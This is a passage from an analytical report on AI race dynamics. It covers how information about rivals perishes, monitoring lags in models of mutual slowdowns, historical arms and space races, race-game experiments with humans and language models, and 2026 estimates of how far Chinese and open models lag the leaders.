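Published and stolen results both describe a rival at a single moment. An estimate based on them loses value as the rival advances or the source is lost, which is called *perishability*. A laboratory that was far behind in January may have caught up by June. The estimate may also be old when it arrives because of the *monitoring lag*, the time between a rival's advance and when others can observe it. An actor that uses what it has learned may expose its source and lose access to it.

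### How long a report stays useful

The buyer in the earlier example thought its rival was equally likely to be close or far behind, and loosened its limit only if it was about 87 percent sure that the rival was close. Suppose it gets a report that is 98 percent accurate when fresh, but the rival's position then changes. A close rival falls far behind at a rate of 0.5 a year, and a far one catches up at the same rate, so there is about a 4 percent chance of a switch each month. After t years, the chance that the report is still right is

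accuracy = 0.5 + 0.48e^(−t)

| Age of the report | Accuracy | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 98% | 0.022 |
| 1 month | 94% | 0.014 |
| 2 months | 91% | 0.007 |
| 3 months | 87% | 0 |

The report loses half its value in the first six weeks, although its accuracy falls only from 98 to 93 percent. After three months it is still right seven times out of eight, but it can no longer change the buyer's limit.

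A more accurate source would not help much. A perfect report would stay useful for three and a half months, only two weeks longer than one that is 98 percent accurate. If the rival changed position half as often, the 98 percent accurate report would stay useful for six months. Slow-changing facts, such as how many data centres a rival has, therefore stay useful for longer than test results for its best system, though they may be a weaker guide to its capability.

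When outsiders learn about a rival's capabilities after a delay, a report on them is already partly out of date when the buyer receives it. With a two-month delay, a report that was 98 percent accurate is only 91 percent accurate on arrival and expires a month later. Once the delay exceeds three and a half months, even a perfect report can't change the limit.

The example treats catching up and falling behind the same way. If a close rival never fell behind, a report of "close" would never go out of date. A report of "far" would become less reliable each month, but the buyer would need about four years without further news to become 87 percent sure that the rival had caught up.

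### One careful study or many quick checks

Suppose the buyer must set its limit on some day in the next year, with every day equally likely. It can commission one study now that is 98 percent accurate, or run a monthly check that is 92 percent accurate. The study helps only if the decision comes in the first three months, so on average it is worth 0.0026. The monthly checks are worth 0.0061, even if the buyer looks only at the latest one. The checks are the better purchase unless a year of them costs more than about 2.3 times as much as the study.

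If the buyer knows the date of the decision in advance, the study may be the better choice. A study finished just before the decision is worth 0.022, compared with 0.010 for a check on the same day.

An expired report can still help if the buyer combines it with a newer one. Six months after the careful study found a close rival, the buyer is only 79 percent sure that the rival is still close. If an independent check that is 85 percent accurate also finds that the rival is close, the buyer becomes 96 percent sure, even though that check is too weak to change the limit by itself.

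A study done shortly before a decision can be worth more than a more accurate one done earlier. If the decision is six months away, a 98 percent accurate study done today will be worthless on its own by then, while a 90 percent accurate study done a week before the decision is worth 0.004. A buyer that can afford only one study should usually wait, the main exceptions being when the source may close before then or when the buyer needs months to prepare its response.

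### When using a source destroys it

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treats spies, cracked codes, double agents and new weapons as the same kind of resource. Using one to surprise an opponent usually risks revealing it, so its owner must decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extend the model to flaws in a target's computers, which an attacker can use for spying or sabotage. *Stealth* is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner uses it now, and *persistence* is the chance that it will still work if the owner doesn't. The owner knows the current stakes but not next year's. A gain next year counts for 90 percent of the same gain today. Under these assumptions, the owner should use the resource when

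current stakes > 0.9 × (persistence − stealth) × value of the resource

where the value is what the owner can expect to gain from it over time by following this rule.

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. If persistence is 80 percent and stealth is 40 percent, the resource is worth 5.77 and the right-hand side is 2.1, so the owner should act when the stakes are 3 or more. If the resource is certain to last unused but has a 50 percent chance of surviving use, the owner should wait for stakes of 4 or more. If persistence is 10 percent and stealth is 5 percent, the owner should use the resource at once, whatever the stakes.

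The distribution of the stakes matters too. If they are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 instead, the owner in the 80 and 40 percent case should wait for stakes of 8 or more, and so act in half of all years rather than two-thirds. Holding back therefore makes most sense when using the source is likely to expose it, when the source would last if left alone, and when a few decisions matter far more than the rest.

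Persistence and stealth can differ greatly in practice. According to figures that Axelrod and Iliev cite, attacks through previously unknown software flaws last 312 days on average. Of the hundreds of flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent within three years, so an unused flaw of that kind would probably have lasted. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, needed four unknown flaws at once, so Axelrod and Iliev infer that it was unlikely to last, which gave its owners a reason to use it early.

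A racer can't save a report about a rival for later, because it will soon be out of date. But it can protect its access to the source by continuing to collect reports and acting on them visibly only when the decision is important enough, or by choosing actions that have another plausible explanation. During the Second World War, the Allies used decoded German submarine messages extensively to steer merchant ships out of danger, since a change of course could be luck. They used the messages more selectively to attack the submarines, probably because repeated attacks at the right spot, which were harder to explain, might have prompted Germany to improve its codes.

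The rule depends on probabilities that the owner has to guess. Axelrod and Iliev also assume that the stakes in one year don't depend on those in the year before. In a technology race, the stakes may rise as the racers approach a dangerous capability, which would be a reason to wait longer before using a source.

Rivals, too, can save a means of deception until the stakes are high. Axelrod warns that leaders may be overconfident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large, and that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception. A rival that controls a double agent, for example, has reason to let the agent report truthfully on small matters until a lie would be most valuable. A source's good record on routine questions is therefore weak evidence that it will be right about a decisive one.

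### Hidden progress during a mutual slowdown

In the buyer's example, old information leads to worse decisions. In a longer race, it can also prevent rivals from slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh show this by adding a monitoring lag to their model of two firms that can change speed at any time.

Each firm develops its technology at a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. If both firms start level with safety research and develop at speed g, there is no risk of disaster. This is called *pacing*. Each firm deploys its new capabilities after a delay L. Until then, the rival cannot see them, and they neither bring in profit nor create danger.

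A firm that breaks the slowdown can develop at speed 1 while its unsuspecting rival continues at speed g. By the time the rival can respond, the firm has built a lead of

L × (1 − g)

If g is 0.5 and the lag is six months, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but it can't go faster than full speed (1), so it never catches up with a firm that keeps racing. The cheating firm gains a lasting lead, but the race endangers both firms.

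Whether this is worth it depends on how dangerous the race is. Let α (alpha) be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β (beta) the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. The *effective hazard* is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4 gives these conditions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, however short the lag.
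- If the effective hazard is at least that high, but the actual hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than some cutoff, L*.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing whatever the lag.

At the cutoff, a firm gets the same payoff from breaking the slowdown as from keeping to it. For example, suppose α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the firms' discount rate is 3, with a constant hazard whenever the leading technology is ahead of safety. The two boundaries are then 0.5 and 1, and pacing gives each firm a payoff of 0.400. The table shows a firm's payoff from breaking the slowdown when the hazard is 0.75.

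| Monitoring lag | Lead before the rival responds | Payoff from breaking the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.364 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.380 |
| 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.418 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.436 |

The cutoff is therefore a lag of about 0.27. It falls to 0.09 if the hazard is 0.6 and rises to 0.61 if the hazard is 0.9, so firms can tolerate slower monitoring when the technology is more dangerous. At a hazard of 1 or more, cheating wouldn't be worthwhile even if the rival never found out, because a disaster would probably end the cheat's profits too soon. At a hazard below 0.5, cheating is worthwhile even if the rival notices immediately. The model's unit of time is arbitrary, so these lags are not estimates in years.

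Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. Firms could do this by letting outside evaluators, such as the AI testing organisation METR, track their internal research. Faster monitoring makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium, whatever the monitoring lag.

Two assumptions in this version of the model make the result less reassuring for AI. The first is that hidden systems create no danger until a firm deploys them, whereas real systems have caused harm during internal tests. The second is that firms' observations are delayed but always accurate. In the second case in the list, firms sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any sign of cheating. If a monthly check had a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest rival would have a 22 percent chance of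 setting off a race within a year. A real agreement would need a way to investigate alarms, or a milder response than permanent racing.

### When stopping is permanent

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and models the problem behind it.

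Here, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. Only further development creates danger, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a ceiling. The ceiling is the level at which a firm would stop if it knew that its rival, at the same level, was about to stop for good. Neither firm goes past it, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. Either both stop at the ceiling, or one stops earlier and the other continues for a while but stops before reaching it. In one example, a firm without competition would stop at a technology level of 0.51 and the ceiling is 0.59, so competition pushes the firms only a little further as long as they can see each other.

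Suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the first firm to stop loses ground and the danger continues, because its rival is still developing. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are others in which both stop.

Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical example in which the ceiling is zero, so firms that could see each other would both stop immediately. The next table shows the payoffs from their formulas for several average delays, relative to a firm's current rate of profit. "Stop first" is the payoff to a firm that stops while its rival continues until learning of the stop. "Stop second" is the payoff to a firm that continues until it learns that its rival has already stopped.

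| Average delay | Stop first | Stop second | Both race forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.07 | 2.31 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 2.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 | 1.18 |
| None | 10 | 10 | 1.18 |

With an average delay above 15, a firm that expects its rival to race until news arrives does better by racing too, even though each would get more than eight times as much if both stopped together. With a shorter delay, stopping first is better than racing forever, and every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. Each would still rather stop second, so they may go past the ceiling while each waits for the other. Faster news reduces the gain from waiting. Under some further conditions, and with fast enough monitoring, the average distance the firms go past the ceiling shrinks to zero as the delay does.

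These results assume that each firm trusts the other to act rationally. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a rival that might never stop, whatever it learns, and find that faster monitoring can then keep rational firms from stopping. A firm that is supposed to stop at the same time as its rival may be tempted to continue until it confirms that the rival has stopped, and quicker news makes waiting less risky. Suppose each firm in the same example thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If the average delay is 3, two rational firms can agree to stop immediately, but if it is 1, neither ever stops. Below about 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and an immediate stop is possible again.

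At that level of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement that slower monitoring had allowed. The danger is much smaller when trust is higher. If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is rational, and the average delay is 0.1, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 0.3 percent under the paper's formulas.

The ceiling depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could restart, threats to resume could keep a race going past the ceiling, but could also lead firms to stop earlier. The ceiling also depends on the risk ending when development does. If existing systems remain dangerous, stopping removes less of the risk, and firms that already face a high risk of disaster may race for longer because they have so little left to protect.

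### Knowing in time to respond

In the static models, a racer that learns its rival is close can cut its own safety, but it can't respond later to what the rival does. So, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, the problems of observing and coordinating with a rival over time don't arise in Armstrong and colleagues' model. When racers can respond to each other, timely knowledge supports restraint because each knows that the other will soon notice any change.

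Before a one-off choice, a racer needs to know how capable its rival is on the day it chooses, and a single excellent study might be enough. During a slowdown, the racer needs to notice quickly if the rival speeds up. A single study would be nearly useless for that, because the rival could start racing the day after the study ended.

Even a long race may end with a final, irreversible deployment. A racer about to make that deployment has a reason to cut back on safety if it learns that its rival is equally advanced, so frequent monitoring is most useful while both sides can still change course.

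## What racers did when they learned or misjudged where they stood

Racers in the formal models are often unsure about one another, but they are never confidently wrong. Real governments have sometimes been confidently wrong about their rivals. The United States twice expanded its nuclear weapons programmes because it feared a rival that was far behind. Between those two expansions, it came second in a contest that it could probably have won.

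### The German bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany organised its first uranium research within months. Many physicists on the Allied side had fled Nazi rule, knew how able their former colleagues were, and feared that Germany had a head start. The American government had little evidence of whether it did when it committed to building a bomb in 1942.

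By early 1942, the German army had decided that an atomic bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. Werner Heisenberg and others continued small reactor experiments, none of which achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

British intelligence concluded by early 1944 that Germany's nuclear work was small, but Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, wanted proof. In late 1943 he had helped set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that a leading German physicist had left behind in Strasbourg, and they convinced him that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. In April 1945 the mission found the last German reactor experiment in a rock cellar at Haigerloch.

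The Manhattan Project continued almost unchanged after the Allies learned that Germany had abandoned its atomic bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after hearing the news, and he appears to have been the only scientist who left for that reason. The others tested a bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

By then the project no longer depended on the fear that had started it. Its military committee had discussed the Japanese fleet as a possible first target in May 1943, and Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. The project cost about two billion dollars, which officials expected to have to justify to Congress. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. Historians disagree about how much each motive mattered, but together they meant accurate news about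 Germany came too late to affect the decision. It might have mattered far more in 1942. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote a 1947 *Newsweek* article in which Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

The Germans misjudged their position too. They thought they were ahead and saw no need to hurry, while the Allies, who actually were ahead, hurried because they feared they were behind. Heisenberg and nine colleagues were prisoners in an English country house when they heard about Hiroshima, and hidden microphones recorded several of them refusing to believe it.

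It is harder to show that the false estimate made the project less safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the decision to go ahead with the test despite Edward Teller's fear that it could ignite the atmosphere. But they also say the project team had already shown that this was unlikely. Following Daniel Ellsberg, they note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was clear. If so, fear of Germany can't explain all of its risk-taking.

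Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the project to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much closer extra effort would bring a bomb. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller, and by 1944 the project was using 0.4 percent of American GDP. They argue that scientists published freely while decisiveness was low and cut corners once it was high. The growth in spending fits their account, but how freely scientists published measures their openness rather than their safety.

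In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing. He inferred that the United States had a secret bomb project and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, in August 1957. The first American ICBM, Atlas, made a successful short flight four months later and flew its full range in November 1958. The Soviet Union therefore did lead in the technology, but only briefly. American officials badly misjudged how many missiles the Soviet Union would build.

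The US intelligence agencies recorded their joint judgements in National Intelligence Estimates, which the government has since declassified.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961, about 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (Air Force) |
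| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

Emery-Xu and colleagues put the number of Soviet ICBMs in 1961 at four, compared with about 40 American ones. The first Soviet ICBM was large, slow to prepare for launch and expensive to base, so the Soviet Union deployed only a handful while it developed better ones. Khrushchev hid this weakness by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

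The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in response, gave the highest estimates. The agencies also had a legitimate reason to disagree, because their evidence was incomplete. American U-2 spy planes had found no deployed ICBMs, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights over it stopped when a U-2 was shot down there in May 1960. An analyst who expected hundreds of missiles could assume that they were in areas the planes had not photographed.

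In August 1960, the first successful Corona satellite mission returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. Analysts needed wide coverage to rule out hundreds of missiles, because photographs of a few sites couldn't show that there were none elsewhere. By September 1961, further missions had photographed enough of the likely sites for the agencies to cut their estimate of Soviet missiles sharply, though the Air Force still dissented in favour of a higher figure.

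The correction didn't stop the American expansion. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters he saw no gap, but in March Kennedy asked Congress for money to speed up the Polaris and Minuteman missiles. The American ICBM force kept growing after the September estimate until it levelled off at 1,054 missiles in 1967. That year McNamara said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. This is a plausible explanation for the early decisions, but it doesn't explain the orders that followed the correction. The Air Force and its supporters in Congress had pressed for those regardless of how many missiles the Soviets had.

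Khrushchev's bluff backfired by helping to persuade a stronger rival to extend its lead. In October 1961 the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, exposed the bluff in a speech that made American superiority plain. The next year Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Cuba from invasion and, many historians think, to offset the imbalance quickly. If they are right, public knowledge of a large gap contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

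The Soviet Union, whose leaders knew how few working missiles they had, also made the race's clearest sacrifice of safety. In October 1960 a new missile, the R-16, exploded on its launch pad and killed dozens of people. Technicians had been repairing it with its fuel tanks full, under pressure from Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, who died in the explosion.

### Sputnik

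On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the launch surprised American policymakers, who had underestimated Soviet progress. The public was certainly surprised, but in March 1957 the US intelligence agencies had jointly judged that the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite that year.

President Eisenhower had that information and didn't speed up the American programme. In September 1956, a US Army rocket had already flown high and fast enough that it might have put a small satellite into orbit with one more working stage. Eisenhower's government preferred Vanguard, a slower and more civilian project, partly because it wanted other countries to accept satellites passing overhead before it launched any for spying. The government mainly misjudged how much coming second would matter to the public and to allies, and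 better intelligence about Soviet rockets wouldn't have corrected that.

The United States responded quickly. Vanguard's first attempt to launch a satellite, in December 1957, was also the first flight of the complete rocket with all stages live. The White House had announced the launch in advance, and the rocket exploded on the pad in front of the press. The Army launched Explorer 1 at the end of January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. Congress created NASA, the civilian space agency, later that year, and between 1964 and 1966 NASA received more than 4 percent of the federal budget.

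Sputnik also distorted estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build or keep ready to fire. The launch proved that the country had a powerful rocket, but many Americans also treated it as evidence of numbers, which it was not, and the estimates rose over the following year. Commentators invoked Sputnik again in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised its American competitors with its R1 model.

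Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the space race was less risky than many other races, and they mention the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but that happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon. Two accidents in 1967 are more relevant. A fire killed three American astronauts during a ground test for Apollo, and Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of his hurried Soyuz flight failed. These accidents suggest that both sides accepted more danger to go faster. But each accident killed a country's own crew and did not harm its rival.

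### Sorting the cases by gap and information

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four cases to illustrate their model of how luck and knowledge affect a race. In a table, they rate the risk a laggard takes when it faces a capable leader.

| Information regime | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Low: South Africa's nuclear programme | High: the ICBM race |
| Public | High: the space race | Low: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

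The South African entry fits worst. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that South Africa assembled its first "thermonuclear" weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. The total of six is right, but none was thermonuclear. A thermonuclear weapon uses a fission explosion to set off fusion. South Africa's weapons were gun-type fission devices, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, as the Hiroshima bomb did. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993, after South Africa had dismantled it, and international inspectors examined the records and remaining material. South African scientists had studied more advanced designs but built none.

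The correction matters for the table because six simple fission bombs did not put South Africa close behind the superpowers, which had tens of thousands of weapons between them. The programme was also only partly hidden. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed it, and foreign pressure led South Africa to abandon the site. No other state in the region was close to building a bomb, so there would probably have been no race even without secrecy.

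The ICBM race fits its place in the table better with the Soviet Union as the laggard. Under private information, the model predicts that a weak racer cuts safety because it knows it is weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the United States as the laggard, but it was strong and had overestimated its rival, and the model doesn't allow for that kind of error. Their evidence that the United States took risks is the number of missiles built, which doesn't measure how carefully they were built. The Soviet Union knew it was short of missiles, and the launch-pad disaster happened there.

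In the space race, the Soviet lead in satellites was small and the launch of Sputnik was public. The United States sped up in response, which supports the prediction about effort. The evidence on safety comes from a decade later and is weaker.

The last entry assumes that states far behind the nuclear powers know this and so don't try to catch up. Most states have stayed out, though alliances and the treaty's offer of civilian technology are also part of the reason. Emery-Xu and colleagues name Argentina and Brazil among the capable states unwilling to race. But both had run secret enrichment programmes, and they stopped competing as they opened their facilities to each other, which led to a joint inspection agency in 1991. In that case, knowing about each other's facilities supported restraint between two roughly level countries, as in the models of repeated races.

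The table also does not fit well with the model it is based on. In the earlier results for enmity 0.9 and decisiveness 5, a racer far behind the leader took more risk than evenly matched racers did. The race as a whole was safer only because the careful leader usually won.

Four cases, each chosen to illustrate a prediction, couldn't confirm the model even if they all fitted it. They are more useful for showing what the model leaves out, especially false beliefs and programmes that continue after their original purpose is gone.

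### People in an artificial race

A July 2026 experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han found some sign that players take more risks when they are behind. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Paired players chose between safe and unsafe moves for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. A winner could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

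In the preregistered comparison, people facing maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent chose the unsafe move almost equally often (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations). Both groups chose it less often than people facing a maximum risk of 10 percent, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results.

The prize may explain why the higher risk had so little effect. In a nine-round race, two players who always move safely can each expect 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe move while the other keeps moving safely finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even allowing for the chance of a setback, that player's expected score rises to 103 when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 99 when it is 90 percent. The experiment has the same sudden jump in payoffs as the 2013 model.

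The effect of position is less clear than the study's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, suggests. In the fullest regression, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about 26 percent if both players had just moved safely. But if the player's own last move was unsafe, each step of lead appears to have raised the odds by about 20 percent. This may be partly because players get ahead by making unsafe moves, so the leaders include people who were taking risks from the start.

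Players responded more consistently to what their opponent had just done. After making a safe move, their odds of choosing the unsafe move next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe as if the opponent had played safe. Even this result depends on the method of analysis. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the ratio was only about 1.3 and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

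### Language models in the same race

Researchers have since used the game to test language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 340 of the human players with 420 records of play from seven models, 60 from each. The table shows how often each group chose the unsafe move in the first five rounds.

| Population | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
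| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The third Gemini model fell between the other two. The averages don't show that play varied more among the humans than among the Claude Opus 5 players. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of play, they found eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the humans, while the Claude Opus 5 players all fell into just two.

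The models also responded differently to being behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. Giving it a risk-taking personality in the prompt affected its behaviour more than its position did, and raised those rates to 63 percent in the lead and 50 percent in last place.

These results are weak evidence of how a model would behave if it were advising a real developer, because it is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this closely for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. The check shows that a model can choose plausible moves even when it usually can't work out their results,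 though the seven other models may not have been as confused.

Neither study varied what players could see of their rivals. The human players could always see their opponent's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, and the researchers changed only the maximum risk. Pham and colleagues changed the wording, the personality in the prompt, the number of players and the help with arithmetic, but every player in a round saw the same state of the race. The studies can therefore compare players who see that they are ahead with those who see that they are behind, but they can't show whether either group would be more careful if it didn't know its position.

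A direct test would hide the opponent's progress from a random half of the pairs and change nothing else. To resemble the models, it would also need a setback that wipes out both players' earnings, so that each player's risk-taking endangers the other player.

### Secrecy and theft in simulation games

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI, between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Teams usually represented the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they chose policies and divided their research effort without knowing what the others were choosing, and could keep either decision secret. A facilitator then decided what happened.

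Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. The victims often learned late in a game that a rival had copied the work their lead depended on. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the Chinese government secretly hacks into Alphabet to monitor and copy its research. When one operation does both, the game can't separate the effect of knowing about a lead from the effect of erasing it.

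Even when all research was public, the companies almost always raced. In quite a few games, the side that was behind learned from published research or by spying that the leader was building the most advanced kind of AI, and attacked to stop it. This is closer to the bomb-builder model, where a state that fears a rival's weapon may strike first, than to a race in which the side that is behind simply cuts back on safety.

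Teams also signed agreements to slow down and then secretly continued their research. Such defections were common in the few games that had these agreements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that military build-ups were sometimes less destabilising than build-ups of hacking ability, and suggest this may be because military forces grow in public view.

They also report that no team ever delayed its most advanced system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to do so, but it doesn't necessarily follow that real developers would behave at least as badly. The players knew that the session was about to end, that the disaster was imaginary, and that a dice roll would decide whether the system was safe. Some may have just wanted to see what happened.

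The way the evidence was gathered is a further limitation. The three facilitators helped to design the game, judged the players' actions and then wrote the paper from their recollections. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also talked to one another about their games throughout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers would be. The rules encouraged some of the behaviour they observed by giving teams hacking power as a resource and secret actions as an option. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

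Role-play is better at suggesting moves that a formal model leaves out than at showing how often people would make them. Two such moves came up in the games, stealing a lead and attacking a leader. Both become possible only when someone learns where a rival stands.

### What the cases and experiments support

Bad news about a rival seems to change behaviour more readily than good news. The United States responded to Sputnik by launching a satellite within four months and creating a new space agency within a year. The Alsos findings and the satellite photographs of 1961 showed that a feared rival was far behind, and neither led to a comparable slowdown. In the models, a leader that learns it has a large lead gives up some of it to improve safety. But in these cases, the leader had found other reasons to continue, and its programme had gained supporters.

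The pattern rests on a few famous cases, and historians would be less likely to notice a government that quietly dropped a project after reassuring news. Rotblat's departure and the settlement between Argentina and Brazil show that restraint is possible. But if the pattern is general, reassuring information is worth less than the earlier calculations imply, unless it arrives before the programme has grown or the actor has committed in advance to slowing down when it learns that its rival is behind.

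In the experiments, human players responded more consistently to an opponent's last move than to being ahead or behind. This is a reason to watch a rival's conduct as well as its capability. It also suggests that a racer that wants its rival to be careful may gain more by showing its own caution than by revealing how advanced it is. This inference is tentative because the effect was weaker in the stricter analysis and the players risked only their own earnings.

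This evidence does not settle whether a race is safer when capabilities are public or private. That would require comparing the same race with and without the information, and neither the historical record nor the experiments so far allow this. The ranking of the information regimes still depends on the models and their assumptions about luck and enmity. History more firmly supports a narrower claim, that overestimating a rival can start or enlarge a dangerous programme and that correcting the estimate years later may not undo the effect.

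## How AI rivals' capabilities are estimated in 2026

AI developers usually sell their models or give them away, so rivals and governments can test them directly, whereas American analysts in 1960 had to estimate the number of Soviet missiles from photographs of part of the country. In 2026 most independent tests put the best Chinese models, and the best "open-weight" models (those anyone can download and run), between three and eight months behind the leading American ones. The testers disagree partly because they measure different things. They also rarely see unreleased systems.

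### How a test score becomes a number of months

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI (2026) used nine sets of tasks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fitted a capability to each model and a difficulty to each task, so that

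chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(capability − difficulty)))

CAISI's published scale uses the same curve that the race models use for the chance of winning. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 should succeed about 24 percent of the time. CAISI put DeepSeek V4's lag at eight months because the closest American model, GPT-5, was about eight months old.

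DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. This differs from CAISI's estimate mostly because of the choice of tests. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 91 percent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. DeepSeek could choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results.

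Developers can also tune a model towards public tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests, compared with private ones, understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some public tests are also too easy to separate the best models. On one mathematics contest, GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent and the much weaker GPT-5.4 mini scored 93 percent, but on PortBench they scored 78 and 41 percent.

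Other errors make a rival look weaker than it is. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, its mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Testers who run an open model through a poor hosting service can also get worse results than its developer would.

The tests themselves are quick. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release, and a joint British and American assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, took one week. Most of the monitoring lag comes before release, when only the developer has the model.

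### Why the estimates disagree

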